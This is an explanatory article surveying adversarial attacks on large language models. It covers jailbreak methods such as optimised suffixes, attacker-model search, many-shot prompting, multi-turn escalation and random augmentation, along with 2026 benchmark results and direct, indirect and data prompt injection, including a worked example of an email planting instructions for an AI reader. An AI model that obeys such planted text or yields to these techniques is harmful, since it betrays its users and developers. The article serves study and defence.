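# Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models and the Case for Funding Fundamental Research on Them

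## What counts as an adversarial attack on a language model

An adversarial attack on a large language model is a deliberate attempt to make the model behave in a way that its developer or user meant to prevent. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Some attackers are the model's own users, who try to get it to supply harmful material such as instructions for a weapon. Others attack indirectly, by hiding a command in a web page for somebody's AI assistant to read or by planting text where a developer will later collect training data. Still others send large numbers of queries to recover private material that the model memorised. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks, is older than chatbots. It first dealt with attacks on spam filters and then on image classifiers,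 and much of its vocabulary still comes from that work.

### How a deployed model is assembled

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or a fragment of one. Software splits the incoming text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

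*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes a typical sequence for training a language model. The developer first trains the network to predict the next token across a vast quantity of internet text, which gives it many abilities, including some the developer does not want. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of example answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second network scores its outputs highly. These later stages include safety training, which teaches the model to follow its developer's rules and to refuse some requests. Safety training curbs unwanted abilities but does not necessarily remove them, so an attacker can try to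 bring them back.

A company then builds a product on the model, such as a financial assistant. The company writes a standing instruction, called the system prompt, that tells the model to be helpful and concise about finance. When a user asks for a firm's net income in some quarter, software searches a database for relevant documents, such as an earnings announcement, and puts them alongside the question. The system prompt, conversation, question and documents all go into a single sequence of tokens, called the context, which the model continues. Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data have no separate channels.

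Two more layers usually surround the model. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block forbidden content. Tools let the model act. Software runs the model's output as a web search, an email or a command, then feeds the result back into the context for the next step. A model in such a loop is an agent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count all of this as the system under attack, along with stored memories, monitoring and the human operators. They reasonably argue that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that has permission to write to a database. Some leaks also have nothing to do with the network's weights, as when the search step gives a user documents they have no right to read.

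### Goal, access and budget

Calling a model "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

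Vassilev and colleagues list four goals an attacker may have: to deny other people the service, to make the system misperform in the attacker's favour, to obtain restricted information, and to get round the owner's limits on use. They add the last especially for generative models. An image classifier fails when it assigns the wrong label, but a language model's response may be a failure because it leaks something, follows a planted instruction or misuses a tool. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes the criterion of failure as behavioural and contextual. The criterion also depends on the developer, so the same response can be a breach for one model and acceptable for another. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that some benchmarks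 score compliance with copyright as a security property, although different developers train their models toward different objectives.

An attacker's access consists of what they can see and what they can change. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. Some services fall in between and also reveal the probabilities behind each token. An attacker may control only their own queries, or they may be able to change documents that the model will read, part of its training data, or the weights themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights. Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. Under it, the defender may rely only on small secrets that are easy to replace,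 such as a key.

The attacker's budget covers queries, computing time, money and skill. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of attacks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat the number of queries as part of any security claim, because changing the number allowed can change the measured result even if the attack stays the same. A teenager with a free account and a spare afternoon represents a different threat model from a well-funded team with a copy of the weights, and a defence that stops the teenager may do nothing against the team.

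A language model can produce a bad output without being attacked. For example, nobody has attacked a chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude simple inaccuracy from their subject. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish attackers by intention, counting people who deliberately exploit a weakness but not those who find it by accident.

Open misuse is also different from an adversarial attack. If somebody asks a model for a batch of fake product reviews and the model writes them, the purpose is bad, but the user had no resistance to overcome. For the same reason, Hong and colleagues measure how often models comply with plainly worded harmful requests separately from how often they comply after an attack has disguised the request.

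Researchers have no agreed standard for which inputs count as valid attacks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the field's progress, shows this with the case of a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model's output is harmful, but the user learns nothing new from it.

### The original adversarial example

The modern study of attacks on neural networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who made an image classifier mislabel images by altering them so slightly that a person could hardly tell. They found the alterations by searching for changes that most increased the network's prediction error. The same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

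In symbols, let x be the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on that change. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in ordinary image files.

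*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs. With ε = 0.007, roughly one step on the 255-step scale, and weights of size 0.01, the total rises by 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the total by about 0.03.

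Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

minimise over θ the average, over pictures and labels (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents training the network to withstand it. If the defender could drive the quantity close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network, even one nobody had thought of. In practice, researchers can only approximate the inner maximum. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against a strong white-box attack, which they believed to be a record. Rando and colleagues call this a "toy" problem and report that it remains largely unsolved. Theorists are also still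 working on it, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Language has no natural counterpart to ε. Images need a limit because the right answer depends on the picture. An attacker who replaces the cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing, so the altered picture must still look like a cat. A developer who forbids instructions for explosives forbids them whatever the input, so the attacker may write anything, as Rando and colleagues argue. Text also comes in whole tokens, with no equivalent of a faint change in brightness, and a one-word edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) recounts how researchers who attacked earlier and smaller language models confined themselves to edits that a reader would overlook, such as changed characters, synonyms or an irrelevant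 extra sentence. Someone attacking a chatbot has no reason to keep the edits inconspicuous. Researchers could impose an artificial limit, for instance on the length of the text an attacker may add, and Rando and colleagues favour well-defined sub-problems of this sort, but most researchers have preferred to study attackers without limits.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Random testing estimates how often a system fails on typical inputs, but it can miss rare failures that an attacker might find quickly by searching for them. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

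Even much cruder attacks can be likely to succeed when repeated. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, so that a developer could fairly report that the model resists it in 99% of attempts. If each try is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries and about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) in 200. If the developer makes the attack ten times less effective, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries falls to about 18%. That is real progress, but about 2,000 tries bring the chance back to 87%, and a short program can send 2,000 messages.

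The benefit of repeating an attack depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If a 1% success rate means that the attack always works on one forbidden request in a hundred and never on the rest, repeating it on the same request gains nothing. An attack success rate therefore has to specify whether it is a share of attempts or a share of targets. Limits on the number of queries, or a ban after the first dozen suspicious ones, also stop the attacker early. But a competent attacker learns from each refusal and does better than independent attempts would.

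How much the difference matters depends on the harm. Tracking the average is sensible when the worst outcome is a rude reply, but when it is a usable recipe for a weapon, one success may be enough to do serious harm.

Preparing a system for random disturbances does not prepare it for an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misread 89.4% of handwritten digits under attack. A similar network trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack still misread 86.2%, while one trained on the attacks themselves misread 17.9%. For language models, Rando and colleagues accept that developers may have made average failures rarer, but judge that worst-case security has barely improved.

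### The main kinds of attack

Sorted by who attacks and through which channel, the main kinds are these:

| Kind of attack | Who attacks | Channel | What it violates | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own messages | The developer's rules on what the model may produce | Mostly third parties; also the developer |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who can write to something the model reads | Web pages, emails, documents, tool results | The instructions of the user and of the application's developer | The user or the user's employer |
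| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Anyone who can add or alter training material | Training data | The integrity of the trained model | Later users; the developer |
| Tampering with weights | Anyone who can modify the model, or who supplies a doctored one | The weights, directly or through further training | Safety training | Third parties; whoever deploys a doctored model |
| Extraction attack | Usually a user with many queries | Queries and the model's outputs | Confidentiality | People whose data the model memorised; the owner of the model or the hidden instructions |
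| Service disruption | A user or an outsider | Costly requests, or content that triggers costly tool use | Availability | The operator, who pays; other users, who wait |

Real attacks often combine several of the types in the table. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of a poisoned document carrying a prompt injection that exposes the system prompt and triggers a tool with too many permissions.

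Specialists also disagree on where these categories begin and end. Vassilev and colleagues treat a jailbreak as one type of direct prompting attack, in which the system's main user enters the attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection or the purpose of one. Hong and colleagues use the term much more broadly, counting harmful retraining and backdoor insertion as jailbreak techniques, and they let one attack carry several labels. Vassilev and colleagues put each of these two attacks in its own class because the attacker needs control of the weights or the training data.

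The most automated classification so far is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, which yielded 2,521 distinct groups. The paper classifies each by its target and by the layer of defence it gets past, and separates attacks that succeed once the model has produced harmful text from attacks that need the model to take an action. This last distinction has become more useful as agents have spread, with hijacking of systems and tools rising from 5% of the distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026. The count excludes attacks made during training, such as poisoning and backdoors. The paper also found that the literature uses 29 different names for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for attack text, which makes any raw count of known attacks hard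 to trust.

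## Jailbreaks by users

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. It can be one message or a long conversation. The attacker usually has only black-box access, through the same chat window or programming interface as other customers.

### Testing the definition

Published definitions mostly agree with this one but differ on which safeguards the attacker has to get past. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards and obtain something the system would normally withhold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the term for prompts that get round a model's refusal training. OpenAI runs its jailbreak test without the classifiers that surround the model in the product, so those classifiers might still block a prompt that succeeds in the test. *Introducing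 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead counts any technique that gets past all of a system's safeguards combined.

A definition also needs a standard of success. An output should count only if the developer forbids that kind of output, the system normally withholds it from someone who asks plainly, and it contains a meaningful part of what the rule is meant to withhold. The hard cases are outputs that meet only some of these conditions.

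In Rando and colleagues' case of the pasted passage, whether the model breaks a rule by repeating the passage depends on the rule's purpose. If the passage explains how to make a nerve agent, the rule is meant to keep that knowledge from people who lack it, so repeating it should not count as a violation. If the passage is a racist tirade, the developer may simply not want its product to produce such text, and repeating it breaks the rule as much as writing a new one would. Maple and colleagues score responses separately for enabling a harm and for legitimising one, which helps distinguish the two situations.

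For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had human markers count an attack as successful only if the model's answer gave usable help with the forbidden request, whether it opened with enthusiasm or an apology. That rule is sensible, but another is more debatable. If the attacker asks for a script to knock a website offline and the model instead produces a working page for stealing passwords, the markers record a failed attack because the attacker did not get what they wanted. This suits a study of whether attackers reach chosen goals, but it undercounts breaches of the developer's rules when the developer forbids both.

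An answer can also look dangerous but be wrong. Timm and colleagues require answers to have enough detail for an expert to assess, but they do not check whether the answers are accurate. They acknowledge earlier evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and cite 2026 research in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

Splitting a forbidden task into innocent parts is harder to classify, because no single answer breaks a rule. Someone can ask for five pieces of ordinary chemistry in five separate sessions and then combine the answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that the parts can even go to different models, with a capable model doing the difficult but innocuous parts and a weaker, less restricted one doing the rest. Splitting a task is a jailbreak if the developer's rules cover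 the whole task and the user hides its purpose to get it done, but grading answers one at a time will not detect this. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Timm and colleagues tried to keep a related ambiguity out of their more technical test requests. They avoided questions that become innocent without the stated motive, such as how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd, and favoured requests for information with little use except harm.

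One success may be luck, so serious testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on most forbidden requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues require a method to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Davies, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, sets a different standard in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The method must get the user through a harmful process that requires many exchanges with the model. This standard is closer to what a serious attacker needs, because a single reply isn't enough to build a weapon.

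### Why safety training gives way

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains jailbreaks as the result of conflicts between a chatbot's training aims, and much later work builds on this explanation. A developer trains a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse forbidden requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a user can make them conflict, for instance by imposing a role or format in which a refusal would be out of place. The model can then refuse only by disobeying an instruction and producing improbable text, and it may have learned to avoid both more strongly than it learned to refuse.

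They also pointed out that a model's initial training covers a huge range of writing, including rare languages, codes and file formats, while its safety training is much narrower and consists largely of ordinary requests in ordinary prose. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form well enough to answer it, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. At least one attack worked for every request in a set drawn from the companies' own safety tests. Some disguised requests failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 only because it could not decode them, so the larger model's extra capability had created a new weakness. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

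Three years later the explanation still fits much of the evidence. Maple and colleagues found that the most effective attacks in their benchmark were role-play and templates, which make obedience conflict with refusal, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request in an unusual form. The explanation has needed one amendment to account for models that reason at length before they answer. Timm and colleagues note that these models are generally harder to jailbreak, because the extra steps give them more chance to notice an adversarial framing and apply their rules. Some added capability can thus help the defence, but general capability does not do so automatically. Davies reports that differences in capability scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and he credits the gains to engineering investment.

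Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is also shallow, mostly changing the first few tokens of an answer. If an answer opens by complying, a safety-trained model tends to continue much as it would have without that training, so an attacker who controls the opening can often get the rest of a harmful answer.

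### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's internal state. At each layer, the model represents the text it has processed as lists of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. For each one, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Erasing the component along that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one small model, they also found that an optimised attack text suppressed the same direction, which ties a successful jailbreak to a specific internal change.

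Refusal probably depends on more than a single direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that each control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's estimate of whether a request is harmful has a separate direction from refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the estimate of harm largely intact, so the model answered even though it still represented the request as harmful.

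The 2026 results from commercial models are compatible with this, though they come from behaviour rather than internal measurements. Timm and colleagues asked the models whether the chemical and explosives requests in their set were harmful. Every model judged almost every request harmful, and refused it when no attack was present. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered such requests under attack, so a lack of information about what counts as harmful does not explain their failures. The attacks may have suppressed refusal while the models still recognised the harm, or disguised the requests so well that the models no longer recognised it.

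The difference matters for defence because a monitor that reads a model's activations can catch an attack only if they still show some sign of the harm. OpenAI relies partly on such monitors. It serves GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its July 2026 family, with classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer as the model writes it.

### The main families of attack

**Optimised text.** Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, brought the mathematics of adversarial images to chatbots. Their method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search with 29 names in the literature. Let r be a forbidden request, s a string of tokens that the attacker appends to it, and t a fixed, agreeable opening to an answer. The attacker looks for the s that solves:

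minimise over s: −log P(t | r, s)

P(t | r, s) is the probability that the model begins its answer with t. The quantity is small when that opening is likely, so the search pushes the model into starting to comply, and the shallowness of safety training does the rest. To make one suffix work widely, Zou and colleagues added the same term up over many requests and several models:

minimise over s: the sum, over requests i and models j, of [ −log Pⱼ(tᵢ | rᵢ, s) ]

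The search uses gradients, so it requires white-box access. But suffixes found on small open-weight models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They often worked on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. The result showed that an attacker could automate jailbreaking. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them fairly easy to filter, and they are now mainly of historical interest as a way to attack hosted chatbots.

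**Search by another model.** An attacker can use a second language model to write the attacks. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an attack, read the target's reply and revise, often succeeding within twenty queries. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights, and the attacks are readable prose. Developers test their own models in a similar way. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and has trained an attacking model by having it compete against defenders.

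**Long contexts full of examples.** Models pick up patterns from their context without retraining. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled long contexts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They found that the attacks became more effective along a predictable curve as the number of examples grew. Larger models, which learn faster from context, were often more susceptible. This is a problem for developers because the attack exploits the same ability that makes long contexts useful.

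**Escalation over several turns.** An attacker can begin with a harmless question on a related subject and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named this attack Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Each message can look harmless on its own, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

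**Images and audio.** When a model accepts images, an attacker can make small, continuous changes to pixel values, which text doesn't allow. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to an image could make early multimodal models produce harmful text, at a time when text-only optimisation often failed on them. A cruder method is to write the request inside an image, which safety training and text filters may not cover. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used no optimisation. They sent randomly altered copies of the same request, as text, images or audio, until one got through. With text, 10,000 tries were enough to break GPT-4o on 89% of requests. Repetition helps because each random alteration gives the attacker a partly new chance of success.

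### How models held up in 2026

Maple and colleagues put 264 forbidden requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then rewritten with known single-message jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, which implies that the five larger models, taken together, hardly changed. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, but Maple and colleagues also suspect that some answers were marked incorrectly and that the models sometimes failed to understand the rewritten request.

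A single message is a weaker attack than a conversation, though. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models without their product filters. Each model received 2,006 single messages, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single messages and 11.16% of the time in conversations. The corresponding rates were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

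Against Amazon's three Nova models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn ones, by 26 to 35 points. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone cannot make a model safer. Cisco's two tests must also differ in something else, probably their requests and tactics, and that difference may account for part of the increases in other models. The figures support the claim that a good single-message score does not guarantee a good conversational one, but they are a less reliable measure of how much conversation helps an attacker.

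The comparison of reasoning modes is cleaner because both versions of the model faced the same tests. Conversational attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on. The success rate of single-message attacks also fell, from 34.15% to 23.98%. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly reported that reasoning made Grok more vulnerable, while Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reported the direction correctly.

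FAR.AI instead tested how cheaply an attacker can find a universal jailbreak of a finished product. Timm and colleagues broke public jailbreaks down into 67 components, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, plus 500 that an experienced tester had put together. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and only attacks that worked on at least half went on to larger sets and finally to all 72.

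| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The differences between companies are far too large to be noise. The expert's attacks worked best in the same places as the random ones, so skill mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. Newer releases are not always more secure. Grok 4.5 blocked the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

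The $58 is an average over everything the search found, but a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and may waste money on near-duplicates of a failed idea. Timm and colleagues modelled such an attacker and estimated a cost per domain of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology was the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the result when it claims that $58 bought an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

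### What zero successes can prove

The two zeros in the table invite the conclusion that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. A short calculation shows how much they support. Suppose a share p of all attacks of some kind are universal jailbreaks, and a tester draws n attacks at random. The chance of drawing no universal jailbreak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

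(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

FAR.AI's 1,000 random draws give a bound of 0.3%. A person chose the other 500 attacks, so the formula does not apply to them. If all 1,500 had been independent draws, the bound would be 0.2%. A bound of 0.3% is a real achievement compared with 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 0.3% of the 100 million combinations in FAR.AI's pool is 300,000, so the pool could still contain a very large number of working jailbreaks.

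Errors in the marking further weaken the zeros as evidence. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human markers and found that it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. If it misses the same share for every attack, an attack that works on 80% of requests will score about 61%, below the 75% bar. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the bar.

The bound also covers only the kinds of attack sampled. Timm and colleagues left out every method that repeatedly queries the target and adjusts to its replies, because running such searches across thousands of attacks would take too many resources. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but drawing more attacks from the static pool would not measure how effective they are.

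The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the omission matters. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article on the blog of the security company Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as stating that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with tools, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to make the model less competent. Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* gives a similar account. Both reports are second-hand, so the details deserve some caution.

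The two findings can both be true. OpenAI reportedly reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that the institute had reported, and FAR.AI tested the model in the week after the system card appeared, so it may have tested a better-defended version. The institute also looked for jailbreaks that survive long agentic tasks, whereas FAR.AI tested chat replies across five domains. But the results had already differed in the same way for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of that model, and FAR.AI's search found none. Two such cases in a row make it likely that skilled people find attacks that are not in a fixed pool of recombined public techniques.

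The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is the more informative measure for the best-defended models. Davies reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months on some models, although testers still broke every system they tried. Seven hours of specialist work will put off a casual user, but a determined group could put in the time.

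## Prompt injection through the content a model reads

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is usually the victim, not the attacker. Somebody else writes text that reaches the model as data, for example in an email or on a web page, and the model treats it as instructions. The resulting action may be harmless in itself. Forwarding a document or marking an email as read breaks no developer's rule, and an assistant should do either when its user asks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives little protection, because the only thing wrong with the request may be who made it.

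Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people were using it for jailbreaks. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is a prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction is worth keeping because a company can ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but banning the victim of an injection achieves nothing.

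### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the attack into the application. A user of the financial assistant described earlier might tell it to ignore its assigned task and write poems, or to print its hidden instructions. The victim is the company that built the application.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the model will read, without using the application directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could summarise the page open in a user's browser, and they found that text on the page could steer it even when the user couldn't see that text. An attacker could also put instructions in imported code, an email, or a passage that people are likely to copy and paste into a chatbot.

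The attack needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, since a capable model can work out the steps. They also warned that the planted text could spread as a worm if an assistant that reads and sends email passed it on to another inbox, where another assistant would read it.

### Why the model cannot simply tell them apart

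Developers use special tokens to mark off the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched documents within the single sequence that makes up the context, and they train the model to give some parts priority over others. But these tokens are also input, the model has learned from examples how much weight to give them, and nothing in the network enforces the priority.

Models can learn quite superficial patterns from those examples. Willison describes research on "role confusion", in which a model identifies whose text it is reading partly by style. When the researchers reworded attack text to look less like the text the model associated with a given role, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although the two versions meant the same to a human reader.

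Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Suppose a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the search box. A visitor can type a quotation mark followed by a command. The database takes the quotation mark as the end of the search term and runs the rest. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

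David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed as cleanly. A database has strict rules about what counts as a command, which programmers can use to stop data from being run as one. A language model has no such rules and only predicts the next token from everything before it. David C concludes, as an engineer's judgement about current models rather than a proof, that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He advises them to limit what a successful attack can do.

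The comparison also fails because an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can store a customer's name without understanding it. Users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a document. For example, a programmer may ask a coding agent to find and apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A barrier that stopped every instruction in fetched text from having any effect would also stop the agent from doing this job.

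### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, a gardening newsletter from a stranger, contains an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to end its summary by recommending tulips.

| Part of the system | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The user's request | Adds the request to the system prompt, which describes the available tools, and runs the model |
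| Model | The system prompt and the request | Produces a call to the email tool |
| Email tool | The call | Fetches the messages and returns each one with its sender, subject and body labelled |
| Agent software | The labelled messages | Adds them to the context and runs the model again |
| Model | One sequence containing the system prompt, the request and every message, including the sentence about tulips | Treats the sentence as part of the newsletter, or obeys it |
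| User | The finished summary | Reads it, and may wonder about the tulips |

If the model follows the instruction in the email, every other part of the system has still worked correctly. The email tool labelled the sentence as body text from a stranger, and the label was in the context, but the model gave the sentence more authority than the label justified.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that included a more harmful version of this case. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing message. The attacker aimed to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline. A log would record the assistant's actions, but few people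 read such logs.

### False facts instead of orders

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection. An agent's own software supplies some of the data in its context, such as the name of an email's sender or the record of a tool call, and the agent relies on this data to decide what to trust. Other data, such as the body of an email, comes from whoever wrote it. Punctuation and labels separate the two kinds of data. If an attacker imitates the punctuation inside an email's body, the model may treat part of the body as a second email from someone the user knows.

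Choi and colleagues express the difference formally. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. Write M for the model's output and + for "with the following text inserted". An ordinary injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

so the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. A data injection succeeds when

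M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

so the model behaves as if its own software had supplied the attacker's text. It continues with the user's task, but on false information.

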